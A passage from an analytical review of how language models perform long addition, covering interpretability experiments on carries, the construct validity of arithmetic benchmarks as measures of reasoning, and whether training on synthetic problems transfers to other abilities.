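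The pattern supports the first part of this conclusion. But a model that was gradually learning long multiplication would probably also have trouble with the middle digits, because they take the most work to compute. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network struggled with them until its training data included intermediate steps. Deng and colleagues compared digits and scores without examining activations, so they could not tell which input digits the models used.

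In another experiment, they added a constant to every sum, as in a + b + 15, or multiplied every product by a constant, as in a × b × 8, and accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. When the models had to give only a remainder, such as the last digit of the sum, accuracy rose by up to 26 points. They conclude that tasks with less varied answers are easier to learn. But a model that calculates would show similar results, because adding a constant takes little extra work and a remainder has fewer digits to get right.

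Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2b uses the same components to add numbers of different lengths. For all 64 pairings of lengths from one to eight digits, they used activation patching to measure the importance of each attention head. The results fell into three groups: sums of equally long numbers, sums in which one number had a single digit, and all other sums. The important heads were similar within each group but differed considerably between groups. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first.

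Sun and colleagues conclude that the model changes its algorithm and that this may explain why it generalises poorly. Their abstract gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as an example, although their results put the two in the same group. The model could also use different heads without changing its algorithm. To line up 7 with 48203917, it has to look for digits in different places than when it lines up two eight-digit numbers, even if it then adds the columns in the same way. The experiment measured only attention heads, while Nikankin and colleagues found that layers of neurons had more effect on the answer. The results are reasonable evidence that the model handles alignment differently, but they reveal little about how it adds.

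### Carries in Olmo 3

Dalton tested both the internal and the written calculations of one model at three stages of its training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is an open model whose developers have released intermediate versions. The SFT version learned from example replies. The DPO version also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. The RL version then had reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. Each version solved 384 sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once with only an answer and once with written working:

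| Version | Answer only | With working | Problems with both replies complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1% | 84.1% | 383 |
| DPO | 83.3% | 80.8% | 312 |
| RL | 86.9% | 93.1% | 291 |

Only the RL version gained significantly from working, but the table does not show that reinforcement learning caused the gain. On the 290 problems that both the SFT and RL versions completed, the RL version's gain was 3.8 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7, which includes zero.

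Memorised sums can explain little of the performance on longer numbers. A search of the public data from all three training stages found 76 of 98 different two-digit problems, one four-digit problem (9999 + 1) and no six-digit problems. The search did not include the much larger pretraining text. All three versions did best when one carry crossed every column, with accuracies of 97% to 100%. They may still be unable to track long chains of carries, since a sum like 9999 + 1 is easy to answer without following each one.

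To find out whether the model represents carries internally, Dalton trained probes on the SFT and RL versions. At the end of the question, the probes correctly predicted the carry into a column 71% of the time for the SFT version and 74% for the RL version, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the working, they did hardly better than guessing. These scores are far below those for Llama 3 8B in *Addition in Four Movements*, but the probes might have done better with more training data, since they took thousands of numbers as input and Dalton had at most 192 problems to train them on.

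Dalton then tried to change the carry. Take 1234 + 5142 = 6376, where no carry enters the tens column, and 2739 + 4147 = 6886, where one does. Both answers end in 6. If one could transfer only the carry from the second problem to the first, a model that uses it should write 6386. Dalton applied this test to 64 pairs of four-digit problems, and counted a success only if the whole answer was as predicted:

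| Intervention | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a part of the activations chosen by training on 1,024 other pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Replacing the activations of the eight tokens before the column calculation | 0% | 0% |

In a separate test, steering along the direction that the probes had found had no more effect than steering in random directions.

The failed interventions do not show that the model does not use carries. They may have targeted the wrong layers, or the carry may be spread over many tokens. If the model had already written that the units give a carry of 1, it may also have reread the carry from that text after the intervention changed its activations.

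A further experiment supports this explanation. Dalton prevented the model from looking back at the phrase where it used a carry, and this disrupted the relevant digit about as much as hiding a random phrase. Hiding the preceding phrase as well, where the carry first appeared, disrupted the RL version significantly more than hiding two random phrases, so the carry was evidently available in more than one place. But hiding both phrases also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry was not the only cause of the disruption.

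Dalton also had each version answer from working written by the others. On the 77 problems for which all three had produced usable working, every version did best with working from the RL version. A test on 100 two- and four-digit problems gives more detail:

| Version that answers | No working | Working by SFT | Working by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| RL | 98% | 91% | 95% |

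The RL version's working was more useful than the SFT version's, but on these fairly easy sums both versions did slightly better with no working. The SFT version had originally reached the correct answer on 90 of the problems and the RL version on 97, so accuracy depended mostly on whether the working was right. On ten problems that both versions could solve without working, the SFT version's working led to a wrong answer. When given this working, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the RL version seven times. The models may have largely copied the result from the working, as the models in *The Readout Shortcut* did. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the written calculation more accurate, but the probes showed no clear change in how the model represents carries.

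### Can a set of heuristics be an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They are right that Llama's rules are not a robust algorithm, since the model makes mistakes even with numbers below 1,000. But if a set of partial rules always gave the right answer within some range of numbers, it would be hard to deny that the set was an algorithm for that range. In the Pizza network, for example, each circle fails on some pairs of numbers, but the circles together solve every problem, and Zhong and colleagues call the method an algorithm.

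A complete table of answers is always right, so perfect accuracy alone does not make something an algorithm. An algorithm also covers many problems with a small number of rules. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for addition are far too few to cover them by storing one answer each. Llama's rules are therefore somewhat compact, like an algorithm's, even though they are not fully reliable.

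These heuristics cannot add numbers of every length. A neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with a 20-digit sum, and no finite set of such neurons can cover all numbers. Combining a rough total with a last digit has a similar limit. For 36 + 59, the estimate has to be within 5 of 95, but for a 20-digit sum it would have to be within 5 of a number around 10²⁰. Column addition avoids this problem because the same 200 column rules apply at every position.

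Partial rules could still work for long numbers if the model applied them to one column at a time and passed on the carry correctly. To test whether a model reuses rules this way, researchers would need to find the activations that represent a carry in one column, change them, and check that the next digit and any later carries change as they should. They could then try the same change in other columns, including some beyond the training length. This is easier in small models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), for example, takes apart an accurate six-digit addition model so that others can build on components that have passed such checks. Dalton knows of no study of general-purpose models that has changed a digit, updated the resulting carry correctly and left the rest of the calculation intact.

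## What does an arithmetic score say about reasoning in general?

Suppose a company announces: "Our model adds 20-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, so it can reason." The first half is a test result. The second half is about an ability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists face the same problem when they infer intelligence or anxiety from a questionnaire. They call the hidden quality a construct, and judge a test of it by several kinds of validity:

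| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the important parts of the construct? | How much of reasoning does addition involve? |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same construct? | Do models that add well also do well at logic and planning? |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other things? | Does addition track reasoning more closely than it tracks, say, the size of the model? |
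| Criterion | Do scores predict an outcome that people care about? | Do good adders make fewer mistakes in proofs or programs? |

The claim that an arithmetic score measures general reasoning is weakest on content, because the test covers only arithmetic. A pocket calculator would score 100% without reasoning. Randomly generated problems also do not cover all of addition, because long carry chains are so rare that a model could fail on them and still score 95%.

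Collections that aim to cover reasoning more broadly devote only a small part to arithmetic. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) presents 50 problem generators for subjects such as formal proofs, planning, games and tables, and only one of them is for plain arithmetic expressions.

### How benchmark papers justify their claims

Many published benchmarks have similar gaps. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 for review.

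About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 16% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty. Some of these figures are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

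One of their recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. In their example, GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they treat calculation as a confounder, meaning that it affects the score but is not part of what the test should measure. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 3 × (12 − 5), and having the grader evaluate it. A model that understood the problem would then lose no marks for a multiplication error. The company does the opposite by basing its claim about reasoning on calculation alone.

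Inferring arithmetic skill from a reasoning score is also unsafe. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Convergent and discriminant validity can be estimated from the scores of many models on many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, begins with a standard formula from psychology:

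x = Lf + e

Here x lists one model's test scores, f lists its hidden abilities, and e lists the errors. The table L gives the loadings, which show how strongly each test depends on each ability. Two tests of the same ability should both have high loadings on it, and a test of something else should have a lower loading.

Model size complicates this method, because larger models do better at almost everything. If addition scores and logic scores each had a correlation of 0.7 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would still have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Someone who saw only the scores might take this as evidence that addition measures reasoning.

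Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. The standard method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. An earlier study had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size.

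Kearns's alternative models each ability as w log n plus a residual, where n is the number of parameters and w is an estimated weight. The abilities affect scores through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This version has three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first matters most for simple counting and formulas, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for tracking a situation through several steps. Long addition could plausibly belong with the first or the third, since it repeats a simple rule but also requires tracking a carry. These data cannot be used to determine which, because the leaderboard that supplied the scores did not include the multi-step arithmetic task for every model.

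A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, not the size term, must have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns instead says that including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion. The new method predicted scores on unseen tasks better on average than an existing one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

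Some evidence from a model's internal states suggests that arithmetic is partly separate from other skills. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 tasks to distinguish states associated with success from those associated with failure. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for the three arithmetic tasks worked better on one another's tasks than on other types of task, and probes for other types also did worse on arithmetic. One would expect this pattern from a distinct arithmetic ability, but the probes may have picked up something about the answer format, since only the arithmetic tasks had numbers as answers.

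Leading companies' own results are harder to interpret. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported on 52 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for the same type of reasoning tended to rise and fall together, but this is weak evidence of convergent validity. Newer models improve on most tests, so scores on even unrelated benchmarks would often rise together. When a harder benchmark of the same type appeared, models tended to score lower on it. Deveci and Ataman suspect that many gains are specific to individual benchmarks, though they acknowledge that the extra difficulty could explain the lower scores.

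### Is column addition reasoning?

Whether an addition test measures reasoning also depends on the definition of reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines it in everyday terms as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Column addition fits this definition well because each digit of the sum follows from the two digits above it and the carry.

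Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose a stricter definition, in which reasoning is a kind of search. The solver starts from a problem x and moves through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), … , stopping at the first sₖ for which H(x, sₖ) = 1

The function fₜ is the step taken at time t, and H checks whether the solver has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the intermediate states, so a fixed series of steps does not count, however long it is.

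By this standard, adding two 20-digit numbers is execution and barely reasoning. After each column, the next step is always to move one column to the left. The carry changes which digit to write but not what to do next, and the length of the numbers determines when to stop. Making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once, is also arithmetic, and a program can check the answer just as easily. But a solver has to try combinations, abandon those that don't work, and stop on finding 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

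The line between the two is not sharp. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides and takes the remainder until it reaches zero. For 252 and 105, the remainders are 42, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. The rule never changes, but the number of steps depends on the intermediate results, so the method meets half of the definition. One could also describe "add with a carry" and "add without a carry" as different steps, and then the carry would determine which one to use. How a task is classified therefore depends on what counts as a step.

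Nwadike and colleagues quote Descartes and Locke in support, but the two do not fully agree. Locke describes reasoning as a search for connecting ideas, while Descartes describes deduction as inferring what follows necessarily from things known with certainty. Every step of column addition is a deduction in Descartes's sense.

Addition is still worth testing, mainly because choosing the right steps is of little use if a model can't carry them out. A proof with 500 routine steps fails if one of them is wrong. Hou and colleagues used long sums to test whether models can keep applying a simple rule.

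Even on this view, a score of 95% is not very impressive. If slips are independent, it means about one slip in every 390 columns. At that rate, a model would complete 500 steps without a mistake only 28% of the time. Reliable execution is also only a precondition for reasoning, so a high score would remove one reason to doubt that a model can reason but would not show that it can. Software around the model can also supply some of the reliability, as it did when a system of many model calls solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

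### Does addition predict other abilities?

Results from 2025 suggest that language models can be good at advanced mathematics without being reliable at answer-only addition. Models from Google and OpenAI won medals at international mathematics competitions that year, while Bie and colleagues found that leading models of the same generation made errors in 20-digit sums. They note that in people these skills are "strongly ordered", with arithmetic as the foundation.

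The comparison is not quite fair, because the medal winners wrote out full proofs, while the addition test required only the answer. When Mohsenvand let newer models reason at length in October 2026, the best made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits. The 2025 gap shows that a model can do advanced mathematics even if it cannot add long numbers without writing out the steps, but it does not show whether advanced mathematics requires reliable written calculation.

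Synthetic tasks have been more successful at the narrower goal of predicting which network designs will work well in larger models. Allen-Zhu leaves out long addition because models can use a calculator, and compares designs on five other tasks: following chains of links, finding everything an item depends on, storing facts, combining stored facts, and handling nested structures like those of grammar.

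In the fourth task, the model has to work out expressions with small numbers, such as (5 × 7) + (3 − 9), and give the remainder after division by 23. Here the total is 29, so the answer is 6. The expressions contain up to 16 operations and the model may not write any working, so it needs to know the tables for numbers below 23 and combine several results internally.

On these tasks, small networks benefited from Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. Transformers could also follow chains two to four times as long as linear models could, though linear models use less compute because they compress earlier text. Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Canon layers again helped weaker designs catch up, and linear models lagged on tasks that required retrieving information. Early results from models with up to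 eight billion parameters also matched several of the predictions.

The prediction about reasoning could not be tested properly at 1.3 billion parameters. In one task, models were told when three people were born and that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, but every model guessed the others' birth years. Benchmark scores also varied randomly by 2 to 4 points between runs, more than many of the differences between designs. These results are evidence that a set of synthetic tasks can help rank designs trained on the same data, but they do not show that the finished model with the highest addition score will also be the best at reasoning.

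### Does practice on synthetic problems carry over?

Training studies test whether practice on one task improves performance on another. A test can predict an outcome even if practising the test would not change the outcome. Vocabulary scores predict school grades, for example, but memorising word lists would probably do little for a pupil's mathematics. Still, if practice at addition made models better at many kinds of reasoning, that would suggest the tasks have something in common.

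The most direct study is *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025). Small models trained on computer-generated arithmetic, either before or alongside other material, scored higher on mathematical reasoning benchmarks. The paper attributes this to better calculation. A model that chooses the same steps but makes fewer calculation errors will score higher on word problems, so the gain need not reflect any change in reasoning. Grading expressions instead of final numbers, as Bean and colleagues suggest, would help separate calculation from reasoning.

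*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with three billion parameters, on a mixture of generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 percentage points, less than the margin of error. On MATH, Llama gained 1.1 points, which could also be chance, and Qwen gained 9.7. Qwen's gain is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with the generated problems, because other Qwen2.5 models had improved on MATH problems even when trained with random rewards.

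Training on algorithmic tasks seemed to carry over much better, raising Qwen's score from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. The 1% starting score suggests that the model may have been giving answers in the wrong form, which training could have corrected without teaching any geometry. No comparable run used only arithmetic for training.

Sileo and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained a model with three billion parameters on ordinary text and instructions, and replaced a fifth of this material with generated problems from one of four collections. The table shows average scores over five runs:

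| Generated problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

The largest gains were on DROP, a set of questions about written passages. These often require counting or simple arithmetic, so they are fairly similar to the training problems. Three of the collections lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, even though the test used only its algorithmic tasks, so training on generated problems evidently doesn't always improve reasoning. An audit also found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a grader that gave full marks for any answer that wasn't blank.

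Results are more encouraging for tasks that involve search or logic. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model was trained only on constraint puzzles after its initial training. By the lenient measure of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, its score on hard olympiad problems rose from 16% to 36%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics, but not with programming. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), training on invented facts helped models combine real ones.

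The content of the problems matters as well as the amount of practice. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on logic problems at five levels of complexity. Training at every level improved performance on other benchmarks, but the size of the gain depended strongly on the level. On the logic problems, accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth, so a model may transfer a skill to new subjects and still fail on longer problems.

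Training on other kinds of data can also help models learn arithmetic. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small networks on abstract sequences, such as nested brackets or patterns produced by a simple rule, and then on other tasks. One of the rule-based patterns helped the networks learn to add reversed numbers, and brackets helped them find an item in a long list. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the structure must have mattered. In larger models, a small amount of this data made later training on text, code and mathematics more efficient.

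None of these studies trained a model on addition alone and then tested it on reasoning without numbers. The evidence for broad transfer comes mainly from puzzles, logic and algorithmic tasks, many of which require a model to choose its steps.

### Why a pass and a failure mean different things

A pass and a failure are not equally strong evidence. A model cannot get 95% of 20-digit sums right by luck, so a pass shows that it has a method that works on most such sums. Whether a pass is also evidence of reasoning depends on how often models that cannot reason would pass.

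Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of models with a general ability to reason would pass an arithmetic test, and so would 60% of those without it, because they had learned addition separately. If you initially gave a model a 50% chance of having the general ability, a pass should raise your estimate to 60% and a failure should lower it to 20%. Now suppose that the test doesn't let models write out their working, and that the pass rates drop to 50% and 40%. A pass would then raise the estimate only to 56% and a failure would lower it only to 45%, so either result would be weak evidence.

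A failure is especially hard to interpret because a model may have an ability and still not show it. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* describes tiny models that failed on three-digit sums even though they had seen all 200 possible columns in training, so missing column rules could not be the reason. The paper notes that a model may have learned every one of these rules and still fail when the same small numbers are laid out differently, such as when 49 is written as 049.

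If a change in the conditions turns failure into success, how much the success shows about the model's reasoning depends on how much of the task the change does for it. The commas that helped GPT-3.5 gave it no part of the answer, but a prompt that works out every column would leave the model little to do except copy.

Researchers also disagree about whether to allow written working, because they are measuring different things. Allen-Zhu forbids it to compare what different networks can compute internally. Nwadike and colleagues want it because a search may need more steps than a single pass through a network allows. A model could fail the first kind of test and pass the second without contradiction.

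### Are human slips a fair comparison?

People make mistakes in long sums too, and a person who got 95% of 20-digit sums right would seem careful and able to reason. A model's errors might be excused in the same way. Bie and colleagues compare models unfavourably with kindergartners, but few kindergartners could add 20-digit numbers.

A fair comparison between a model and a person needs similar conditions. An answer-only test is like asking a person to look at two long numbers and write down the sum from left to right, without notes or corrections. Most people would do much worse at this than with pencil and paper. A model that can write out its working should be compared with a person who can do the same.

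We call a person's error a slip because we usually have other evidence that they know the method. They can explain carrying and often find the mistake when they check. Researchers can look for similar evidence in a model by asking it to check its work, repeating the problem, and examining where the errors occur. Occasional errors at close carries look like slips, but shifting a number by a whole token has no obvious human counterpart.

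Someone deciding whether to rely on a sum can reasonably compare error rates, because the cause of an error makes no difference to them. Inferring other abilities from the score is riskier. We can often assume that a person who has mastered a hard skill also has the easier ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes models that could give the first digit of a product but not the last, although the last is much easier for a person to work out. This reversal is not universal, since Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned models got both digits right, but it shows that what people find difficult is an unreliable guide to what else a model can do.
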